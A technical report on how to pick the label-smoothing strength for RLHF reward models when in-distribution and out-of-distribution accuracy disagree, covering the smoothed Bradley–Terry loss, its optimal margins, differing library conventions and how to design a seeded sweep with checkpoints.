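# Choosing the label-smoothing strength for reward models when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disagree

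## Reward models, smoothed labels and the two accuracy figures

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers use it to pick out good responses or to train a language model to produce more of them. The reward model is trained on recorded choices between responses, and many of those choices are mistaken or disputed. Label smoothing is a small change to training that allows for this by lowering the certainty with which the model has to reproduce each recorded choice. The smoothing strength (ε) sets how far the certainty drops. To choose ε, a developer can run a sweep, which means training the same model several times with only ε changed, and compare the accuracy of the results. The comparison gives no clear answer when one value of ε does best on data like the training data and another does best on data from elsewhere.

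### What a reward model is for

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method that relies on this ability. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. One network learned a reward function from their choices, and a second network learned to maximise that reward.

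Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the same idea to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher. Labellers preferred the smallest resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

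Developers also use reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Reward models are still used alongside such checks. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

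### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the annotator preferred. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) prints several pairs from a public dataset released by Anthropic. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and the annotator chose a response asking what kind of running the user is interested in over one asking what kind of program the user is looking for. In another, a user wants a singer's home address, and the annotator chose a refusal over a response that supplies an address. Ordinary training treats the two records alike, although the second choice is easy and the first could almost as easily have gone the other way.

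To turn such records into scores, nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. A single score has no meaning on its own, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

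The margin (Δ) is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss −log σ(Δ), averaged over the training pairs. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. It never reaches zero, so a wider margin always lowers it. This is true of both the running-routine pair and the home-address pair.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the logistic curve describes real annotators by plotting accuracy against the score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness choices followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their scores implied. Both checks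 used pairs from the same source as the training data.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

A discriminative reward model, one of two common designs, takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs a score, so each response is scored separately. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model gives "Paris" a score of 2.1 and "Lyon" a score of −0.4. The logistic function converts the difference, 2.5, to a 92% probability that people prefer "Paris".

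A generative reward model reads both responses together and answers in text, which can be a single token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the prompt, the two responses and a short instruction to return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. If "Paris" comes first, a probability of 0.92 on the token "A" expresses the same prediction as the two separate scores above. The order of the responses can affect the answer, so GRAM also runs the model with the responses swapped and averages the two probabilities.

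Label smoothing can be applied to the margin in either design. A generative model assigns a raw score to each of the tokens "A" and "B". When those are the only two options, the same logistic function converts the difference between the scores into a probability, so that difference serves as the margin.

### Why recorded preferences are uncertain

Annotators often disagree. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, where guessing would give 50%. Near-ties do not explain the low figure, because the dataset excluded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. But the sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, since the reward models were also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

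OpenAI's labellers, who had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions, did better, agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time according to Ouyang and colleagues. A second group, which was not screened and produced none of the training data, reached 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Later projects report similar rates. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four judgements on each pair from annotators with university degrees and found 67.0% agreement overall.

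Some of this disagreement comes from the question workers are asked rather than from careless work. The crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. To give an overall preference, each worker has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and workers weigh them differently.

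The rate at which annotators agree differs from the share of labels that are correct. Suppose every pair has one truly better response and two annotators each find it, independently, with probability q. They then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a q of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong, while agreement of 63% corresponds to about 0.75, or one in four. These estimates are rough because they assume that the annotators are equally good and that all pairs are equally hard.

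The pairs are not equally hard. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data, sorted a validation set by the average margin across the ten, and had GPT-4 relabel the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded preference on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins. It agreed on 54.4% of pairs with margins around zero and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins, which suggests that most of the recorded preferences in that last group were reversed. GPT-4 also makes labelling errors, but the spread is far too wide for those errors to explain.

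### Where label smoothing comes from

With ordinary labels, the training target for a preference pair is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Throughout this report, ε is the target probability that label smoothing gives the response the annotator did not prefer, so ε = 0.1 changes the targets to 0.9 and 0.1. These targets still favor the recorded choice, but the loss now rises when the model's predicted probability for that choice gets too close to 1, so widening the margin between the two rewards no longer always lowers the loss.

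*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015) introduced label smoothing for an image classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. The method took one tenth of the target probability away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all 1,000 classes, including the correct one. This consistently reduced error by about 0.2 percentage points. With only two options, the same method returns half of the tenth to the preferred response and leaves targets of 0.95 and 0.05, so the paper's setting of 0.1 does not match an ε of 0.1 here.

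Their motive was also different. They worried that a network pushed towards full certainty on its training images would overfit, learning peculiarities of those images that do not carry over to new ones. They did not argue for smoothing as a remedy for wrong labels. With preference pairs, overconfidence and unreliable labels are both reasons to smooth, and they may require different values of ε.

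*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) recounts how the method spread to machine translation and speech recognition. Its survey of published results includes an early case in which two measures disagreed. Smoothing raised the quality score of an English–German translation system from 25.3 to 25.8, but it also raised the system's perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Higher perplexity is worse, because it means the system assigned less probability to the reference translations.

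Before reward models used label smoothing, Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. It changes the model's prediction, whereas label smoothing changes the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues later applied label smoothing to reward models to deal with noisy preference data.

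### Two test sets, two accuracy figures

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it ranks the preferred response higher. The size of the margin between the two scores does not affect accuracy, and a model that guesses at random gets 50%.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on pairs whose prompts, responses or annotators differ from those in training. Changing only the annotators can lower accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out annotators with 69.6%.

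Many experiments on reward models take their ID pairs from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest public collections of preference data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 400,000 of its pairs and held back 8,000 for testing. They used RewardBench as one of their OOD tests, reasoning that its prompts and responses follow a different distribution.

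Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled just under 3,000 pairs for the four main categories of *RewardBench*: 358 in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason why one response is better. For example, a Reasoning pair may contain a correct program and one with a bug, and a Safety pair may contain a refusal and a harmful response. The overall score averages the category scores, so a typical Chat pair counts about four times as much as a typical Reasoning pair.

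This construction explains why OOD accuracy is often the higher of the two. Annotator disagreement limits what any model can score on ordinary preference data, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling of older test sets between 60% and 70%. On RewardBench, a good model could in principle be right every time. An ID score of 72% and an OOD score of 85% therefore do not show that the model is better on unfamiliar material. The valid comparison is how each figure changes when something in the training changes. A high RewardBench score also does not establish how good a model is on new material in general, because leading models scored 20 or more points lower on Malik and colleagues' harder successor, where the model must pick the one right answer among four.

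Two models can rank differently on ID and OOD accuracy. In the GRAM experiments, a discriminative and a generative model were trained from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same Unified-Feedback pairs. The discriminative model scored higher on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs (69.3% against 66.8%) but lower on RewardBench (74.1% against 80.0%). The best ε can also differ between the two measures. In their sweep of GRAM, Wang and colleagues found the best ID accuracy near ε = 0.01 and the best OOD accuracy at ε = 0.1.

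## Working out what the parameter does in your loss

The two best values of ε in the GRAM sweep, 0.01 and 0.1, lead to quite different margins. On a pair that the model can fit freely, the margin stops widening at 4.60 with ε = 0.01 and at 2.20 with ε = 0.1. A few lines of algebra on the loss give both figures. The algebra also shows that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, smoothing changes how confident a reward model is but not which response it prefers, which narrows down how ε can affect accuracy.

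### The smoothed loss, step by step

Label smoothing keeps the ordinary loss, −log σ(Δ), with weight 1 − ε. With weight ε it adds the loss the model would incur if the annotator had chosen the other response. Swapping the two responses turns the margin Δ into −Δ, so the smoothed loss for one pair is

L(Δ) = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary loss. At 0.5, the loss treats both responses equally, regardless of which one was labeled as preferred, so useful values lie between 0 and 0.5.

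A substitution makes the formula easier to read. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ) by e^−Δ gives

σ(−Δ) = e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = e^−Δ · σ(Δ)

and taking logarithms gives log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ. With this in place of the last term, the smoothed loss becomes

L(Δ) = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(Δ) + εΔ

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε per unit of margin. Wang and colleagues derive the same result for GRAM and describe the penalty as a regularization term added to the Bradley–Terry loss. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) applies the same smoothed loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The result also holds for DPO, because the algebra doesn't depend on how the margin is computed.

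At ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 at a margin of 4. The first number in each sum is the ordinary loss, and the second is the term that smoothing adds. Increasing the margin from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the ordinary loss but raises the smoothed loss. Unlike a penalty on large scores, the added term depends on the sign of the margin as well as its size. If the model ranks a pair against the recorded label, the margin Δ is negative and the added term reduces the loss. At a margin of −4, for example, the loss falls from 4.02 to 3.62.

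### The best margin for a single pair

The slope of the loss determines which way training moves the margin. The slope of −log σ(Δ) is σ(Δ) − 1, and the slope of εΔ is ε, so

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − (1 − ε)

While the predicted probability σ(Δ) is below 1 − ε, the slope is negative and training widens the margin. Above 1 − ε, training narrows it. The two tendencies balance where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, which happens at the margin

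Δ* = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

| ε | Targets | Best margin Δ* | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | none (unlimited) | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

As the last column shows, a model trained with ε = 0.2 can't get its training loss below 0.50, so a higher training loss at a higher ε doesn't mean the model is worse. To compare runs with different values of ε, a developer needs a measure that doesn't contain ε, such as accuracy or the ordinary loss on held-out pairs.

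Smoothing adds ε to the slope of the loss at every margin, but its effect depends heavily on the margin. With ε = 0.1, if the model ranks a pair against the recorded label with a margin of −3, the slope changes from −0.95 to −0.85, so training still pushes the model towards the label almost as hard as before. At a margin of +3, the slope changes from −0.05 to +0.05, so a weak push towards a wider margin becomes a weak push towards a narrower one. Smoothing therefore does little to stop the model from learning a reversed label when it currently ranks the pair correctly. It mainly affects pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin, such as the request for a singer's home address in the Anthropic data.

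### Confidence shrinks towards one half

These best margins apply to a pair with a single recorded choice. Suppose instead that many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer response A. Each vote for A sets A's target at 1 − ε and each vote for B sets it at ε, so the average target is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

The average slope is the predicted probability minus this average target, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit every pair therefore predicts (1 − 2ε)p + ε. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version in which ε may vary with the model's prediction, as long as ε stays below one half.

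Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the ranking:

fitted probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

For any ε below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the fitted probability stays on the same side of one half as p but moves closer to it. At ε = 0.1, a true share of 60% becomes 58%, 75% becomes 70%, 95% becomes 86%, and 50% stays at 50%. The response that most annotators prefer still ranks higher, so pairwise accuracy is the same for every such ε. But the shrinkage can matter when the probability itself is used as the reward, as in GRAM, which rewards a response by its probability of beating a reference response. At ε = 0.1 these probabilities would lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which narrows the range of rewards for reinforcement learning.

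In an experiment with music, label smoothing affected a reward model's confidence much more than its accuracy. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, trained the model on pairs of music clips labelled by an AI system, then tested it on pairs labelled by people. Without smoothing, the loss on the human-labelled pairs rose substantially during training and could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. The accuracy curves with and without smoothing differed much less. The unsmoothed model made many of the same choices but was far too confident in the wrong ones.

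The formula also shows that ε is not the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose everyone truly prefers A, but one record in ten is reversed by accident, so the recorded share for A is 90%. An unsmoothed model would predict 90%, while a model trained with ε = 0.1 would predict 0.8 × 90% + 10% = 82%, which is further from the true 100%. With unlimited data, smoothing adds to the effect of random errors instead of undoing it. If setting ε near the error rate helps in practice, the benefit must come from something other than undoing those errors.

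### Why accuracy can still change

Real training differs from these ideal conditions in three ways, and any effect of ε on accuracy must come from one of them.

One is limited data. As Huang and colleagues point out, each prompt appears only once or a few times in a preference dataset. The training data therefore contain one or two votes per pair rather than the share p, and a large network can memorise those votes. Smoothing makes each vote count for less. The target for a pair varies between annotators with variance (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p), which ε = 0.1 reduces by 36%, but smoothing also moves the average target towards one half. Huang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance in the gradient, the signal that updates the network. At ε = 0 the gradient is right on average but noisy, and at ε = 0.5 the noise is gone but the gradient carries no information about which response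 annotators prefer. They find that ε = 2p(1 − p) minimises the squared error for a pair, which gives 0.18 when 90% of annotators agree and 0.375 when 75% do. These values are optimal for a single update on a single pair, so they are not recommended settings for a whole training run.

OOD pairs are an extreme case of limited data, because the training set contains few or no pairs like them. The argument that ε can't change the ranking applies only to pairs the model could fit during training. The ranking of OOD pairs depends on what the network happened to learn from the training pairs, and ε can affect that.

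The effect of smoothing also changes over the course of training. Developers rarely train a reward model until its loss stops falling. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained GRAM for one pass over the data in each of its two stages. At the start, when all margins are close to zero, smoothing only multiplies every gradient by 1 − 2ε. Runs with and without smoothing diverge later, once the easy pairs in the smoothed run reach their best margin and stop contributing to the gradient. In the music experiment, Ma and colleagues found that smoothing made the stopping point less important. Accuracy on their main test set stayed within about a point of 75.3% when they stopped the first training stage anywhere between 2,000 and 20,000 steps. On Music Arena, a separate collection of votes from a public website, however, accuracy began to fall after about 6,000 steps.

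The remaining case is a model that can't fit every pair at once. A small network is one example, but a discriminative reward model of any size has this limit built in.

### Models with one score per response

A discriminative model gives each response a single score, so its margins have to add up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, A must lead C by 4. The true preferences have this property under the Bradley–Terry model, but smoothing them breaks it. The following calculation is this report's own.

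Take three responses to one prompt with true gaps of 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. The true probabilities are 88.1%, 88.1% and 98.2%. With ε = 0.1, the formula (1 − 2ε)p + ε turns them into 80.5%, 80.5% and 88.6%. Converted back into margins with ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the smoothed probability, these become:

| Pair | True gap | Smoothed gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1.42 |
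| B and C | 2 | 1.42 |
| A and C | 4 | 2.05 |

The first two smoothed gaps add up to 2.83, which is more than 2.05, so no set of three scores can produce all three gaps. More data doesn't fix this. If the three pairs are equally common in training, the best compromise puts 1.21 between neighbours and 2.43 between A and C. The model is then underconfident about the close pairs and overconfident about the distant one, even relative to its smoothed targets.

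Smoothing keeps the order A, B, C in this example, as it always does when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Ranking a full set amounts to the same thing. At the best fit, each response's predicted win probabilities add up to the sum of its smoothed targets. Smoothing shrinks these sums by the same factor towards the same midpoint, so they stay in the same order, and a response with a higher sum must have a higher score.

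Smoothing can change the order of responses when the training data compares only some of the pairs. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that is 4.2 better than C, and so 0.2 better than A. The training data compares A with B, B with C, and D with C, but never A with C or D with A. One set of scores fits all the smoothed targets exactly. It places A 2.83 above C, through their comparisons with B, but D only 2.07 above C, because smoothing shrinks a single large gap more than two moderate ones. The model therefore ranks A above D by 0.76, although D is better. A model trained without smoothing on the same unlimited data would rank D above A.

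Real preference datasets often have just one pair per prompt, so chains between identical responses are rare. But a network gives similar scores to similar responses, so chains between kinds of response could matter too. The training data may compare short and long answers only with medium ones, never with each other. It is unclear how often this reverses rankings in practice, but the example shows that smoothing can make a discriminative model less accurate even when data is plentiful.

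A generative model that reads both responses together can return margins of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05 for the three pairs, because its margins don't have to add up. To rank a longer list, Wang and colleagues pick one response at random as a reference and score the others against it. If the model has fitted the smoothed targets, this keeps the true order, since a larger true gap to the reference always gives a larger smoothed gap. But because the margins don't have to add up, a generative model can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a model that gives each response a single score.

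### One setting, several conventions

Two projects that both report a smoothing value of 0.2 may have trained on different targets. Ma and colleagues follow the convention of the original image classifier and replace the target y, which is 1 or 0, with (1 − s)y + s/2, where s is their setting. Their setting of 0.2 gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1, which is ε = 0.1 in this report. This is the same strength as GRAM's setting of 0.1.

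| What the code does with the setting s | Targets at s = 0.2 | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|
| Gives s to the response that was not preferred | 0.8 / 0.2 | s |
| Spreads s evenly over both responses | 0.9 / 0.1 | s/2 |
| Spreads s evenly over a whole vocabulary | 0.8 / almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the formula is missing, the parameter's allowed range can suggest which convention the loss uses. The recorded preference stops affecting the loss at s = 0.5 if s goes entirely to the rejected response, but only at s = 1 if s is split evenly between the two responses. A documented limit of 0.5 therefore suggests the first convention, which this report uses.

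The last row of the table applies to generative models, which assign probability to every token in the vocabulary, including "A" and "B". Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and the code spreads a setting of 0.1 over all of them. When "A" is correct, its target is 0.9 and the target for "B" is less than one in a million. The best margin between the two is then about 14, compared with 2.20 when the smoothing covers only "A" and "B". The setting moves a tenth of the probability onto tokens that play no part in the comparison, and it hardly limits the model's confidence in "A" over "B". Sweeping this version of the parameter therefore tests a different intervention from smoothing over only the two labels.

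The formula from the start of this section still holds when you smooth over the two label tokens, even if the model puts some probability on other tokens. The probability of "A" is the combined probability of "A" and "B" times σ(Δ), so the loss is −log σ(Δ) + εΔ plus a term that depends only on the combined probability. That term trains the model to answer with one of the two letters.

This distinction may explain a comparison in the GRAM paper. Wang and colleagues report that "our" label smoothing scores higher than "vanilla" label smoothing on both ID and OOD pairs. Their formula takes ε from the correct label token and divides it among the incorrect label tokens, so with two labels all of it goes to the other one. They give no formula for the vanilla version. Its results for the three-billion-parameter baseline match those of what they elsewhere call standard label smoothing, also with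 a setting of 0.1, so the two names evidently refer to one method. It most likely covers the whole vocabulary, as smoothing for language models ordinarily does. NiuTrans' *A Generative Foundation Reward Model (GRAM)* (2025), the guide to the project's code, describes the code as a modified version of LLaMA-Factory, a general training toolkit, but does not mention smoothing.

### Settings in common training libraries

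Label smoothing is easier to find in libraries' DPO trainers than in their reward-model trainers. For example, the reward-model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards, is documented in *Reward Modeling*, which gives the loss as plain −log σ(Δ). The trainer does accept a `label_smoothing_factor` option (default 0.0), which it inherits from Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. But the documented loss doesn't include this factor, so setting it to 0.1 may not affect the preference targets.

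EasyDeL, a JAX library, likewise has no smoothing term in its reward-model loss, but it has two optional terms that a reader could mistake for smoothing. A fixed margin m changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − m), which pushes the model to widen the gap between the scores further, the opposite of what smoothing does. A centring term penalises the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps the scores near zero without penalising their difference. Hugging Face also offers centring and recommends a coefficient of 0.01.

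For DPO the usual name is `label_smoothing` and the usual default is 0, but its meaning varies:

| Library and trainer | Parameter | Default | Documented meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, reward model | `label_smoothing_factor` | 0.0 | Inherited; absent from the documented loss |
| TRL, DPO (older) | `label_smoothing` | 0 | Probability that a label is noisy, from 0 to 0.5 |
| TRL, DPO (current) | `label_smoothing` | 0.0 | Used in the Robust DPO and EXO losses |
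| torchtune, DPO | `label_smoothing` | 0.0 | Uncertainty about the labels |
| EasyDeL, reward model | none | – | – |
| EasyDeL, DPO | `label_smoothing` | 0.0 | Smoothing factor against overconfidence |

Torchtune is a PyTorch library for adapting language models. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* links its implementation to a specific past version of TRL's code. The table's description comes from an older version of *DPOLoss*. EasyDeL's *dpo config* defines 0.0 as no smoothing but doesn't give the formula.

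TRL needs the most care because the parameter's effect has changed between versions. In Hugging Face's older *TRL documentation*, passing `label_smoothing` produced "conservative DPO", the smoothed loss described above. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page links the parameter to two other losses, neither of which is the default. EXO requires a value above zero, and the recommended setting is 0.001. In Robust DPO, the parameter is the probability that a label is flipped, and a typical value is 0.1.

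Robust DPO works in the opposite direction from smoothing. Hugging Face describes its loss as unbiased under noisy preferences, meaning that its average over randomly flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. If ℓ is the new loss, this requires

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

for every margin, and the only solution is

ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) − εΔ / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing adds a term proportional to the margin to the loss, whereas Robust DPO subtracts one. With the parameter at 0.1, each unit of margin adds 0.1 to the loss under smoothing and subtracts 0.125 under Robust DPO, so no finite margin minimizes the Robust DPO loss. Carrying `label_smoothing=0.1` over from an old conservative DPO run to the "robust" loss therefore reverses the parameter's effect.

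### Checking the convention with one pair

A developer can find out what a setting does without reading the library's code. The test is to pass a single pair with a known margin to the loss function and look at the result. With a margin of 2 and a setting of 0.1, the possible results are far enough apart to identify the convention:

| Loss returned | What the setting does |
|---|---|
| 0.127 | Nothing; the setting does not reach the loss |
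| 0.227 | Spreads 0.1 over both responses, so ε = 0.05 |
| 0.327 | Gives 0.1 to the other response, so ε = 0.1 |
| −0.123 | Applies the Robust DPO correction |

In DPO the margin includes the scaling factor β, so the value to set to 2 is the difference multiplied by β. For a generative model, the test should give all tokens other than "A" and "B" very low raw scores. If smoothing covers the whole vocabulary, the loss will then be much larger than any in the table, because it penalises the model for giving those tokens so little probability.

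The same test works on a trained model. The developer computes the loss on one batch of pairs with smoothing on and again with smoothing off, then divides the difference by the average margin. For the smoothed loss in this section, this gives exactly ε. The model must have already learned something, because before training the margins are close to zero and the loss is about 0.69 under every two-answer convention in the table.

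## Setting up a sweep that can detect a disagreement

A sweep over seven values of ε will usually show different best values for ID and OOD accuracy even if ε has no effect. If all seven models are equally good and the noise in the two measurements is unrelated, the best values will match only one time in seven, so a mismatch is weak evidence of a disagreement. A real disagreement requires one value to beat another on ID pairs and lose to it on OOD pairs, with both differences larger than chance would explain. Choices made before the first training run mostly determine whether a sweep can establish this.

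### Spacing the values

A reasonable grid is 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where zero is the baseline without smoothing. The other values are spaced roughly logarithmically because, for small ε, the best margin ln((1 − ε) / ε) is close to −ln ε, so multiplying ε by a fixed factor narrows the best margin by a fixed amount. On this grid, each step above 0.01 narrows it by between 0.5 and 1.1. Equal steps of 0.05 would go from no limit on the margin at ε = 0 to a best margin of 2.94 at ε = 0.05, skipping the region where ID accuracy was highest in the GRAM sweep.

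Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used the same kind of spacing for the weight of a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each training batch near zero, trying 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. If accuracy is still rising at the largest ε in the label-smoothing grid, the developer needs to extend the grid to ε = 0.4, because the best value may lie beyond the original range.

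### Holding the rest of training fixed

All runs should share the same training pairs, data order, initial weights, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs (passes over the data). Wang and colleagues trained their baseline reward models for one epoch with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Hong and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their smallest models to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for those with seven or eight billion parameters. Either setup works for a sweep as long as it stays the same for every ε.

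The sweep can use the same learning rate for every value of ε if the optimizer is Adam or something similar. Smoothing multiplies the first gradients by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.3 they are only 40% of their usual size, but these optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the difference. Plain gradient descent doesn't do this, so the developer should repeat a few values of ε at a higher learning rate.

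The stopping point needs different treatment because smoothing affects how soon a model starts to overfit. One epoch could be too long at ε = 0 and too short at ε = 0.2, in which case comparing the models at the end of the epoch would partly measure overtraining. The stopping point can have a large effect on accuracy. In the music experiments of Ma and colleagues, a model trained on 32,000 AI-labelled pairs scored 64.6% on human-labelled pairs at one stopping point and 56.6% at another.

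The stopping point is therefore a second variable in the sweep. A developer can save a checkpoint after every tenth of the run and evaluate them all to get an accuracy for each combination of ε and stopping point. If 0.1 beats 0.01 at nearly every checkpoint, the result doesn't depend on when training ended, but if the order reverses halfway through, the best ε can only be defined for a given stopping point. Learning rates usually decay towards zero over a run, so a checkpoint from the middle, saved while the rate was still high, is not the same as the end of a shorter run. A promising early stopping point is therefore worth testing with a fresh run of that length.

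The conditions for scoring the test pairs should also stay fixed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used an identical command to run the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving to another type of GPU changed 2.7%. The cause is rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic, which can build up as a model writes a long answer. Less error builds up in a single reward score, but it can still reverse a pair whose margin is close to zero. During reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues had their reward models score one response at a time, because padding responses to a common length can distort the scores.

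### Repeating runs with different seeds

The random seed sets the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the layer that produces the score, so two runs with the same ε but different seeds yield different models. Hong and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four seeds. A sweep should use the same four seeds for every value of ε, so that runs with the same seed differ only in ε.

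Seven values of ε with four seeds each take 28 runs. A developer who can't do that many should drop values before dropping seeds, for example by running five values with four seeds each, which takes 20 runs. Comparing seeds at the same ε also measures how much models differ by chance. Suppose two models with ε = 0.1 and different seeds rank 8% of the test pairs differently, while models with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 rank 10% differently. Most of that 10% then comes from randomness in training rather than from ε.

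### What to log besides accuracy

An overall accuracy figure can stay flat while the model underneath changes a great deal. Hong and colleagues evaluated their penalty on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences. In its hard pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the better one does. Accuracy (in %) changed as follows:

| Penalty weight | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
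|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The overall column gives no reason to prefer any weight, yet the strongest penalty gained 8 points on hard pairs and lost more than 6 on easy ones. Another team trained and released the model in the first row, so it may differ from the others in more than the penalty, but this doesn't affect the trend across the other three rows. Which column matters depends on how the reward model will be used. Earlier work cited by Hong and colleagues found that hard accuracy was the best predictor of how well a language model trained with the reward model performs, while easy accuracy predicted almost nothing.

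Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on held-out pairs, reveals confident mistakes that accuracy misses, as it did in the music experiments. Because smoothing makes a model less confident, it helps to compute the cross-entropy again after multiplying all of the model's margins by one constant, fitted on separate pairs. This removes differences in overall confidence and leaves differences in how well the margins separate good predictions from bad ones.

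*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The two correlated strongly but not perfectly, so a model can be accurate and still give misleading probabilities.

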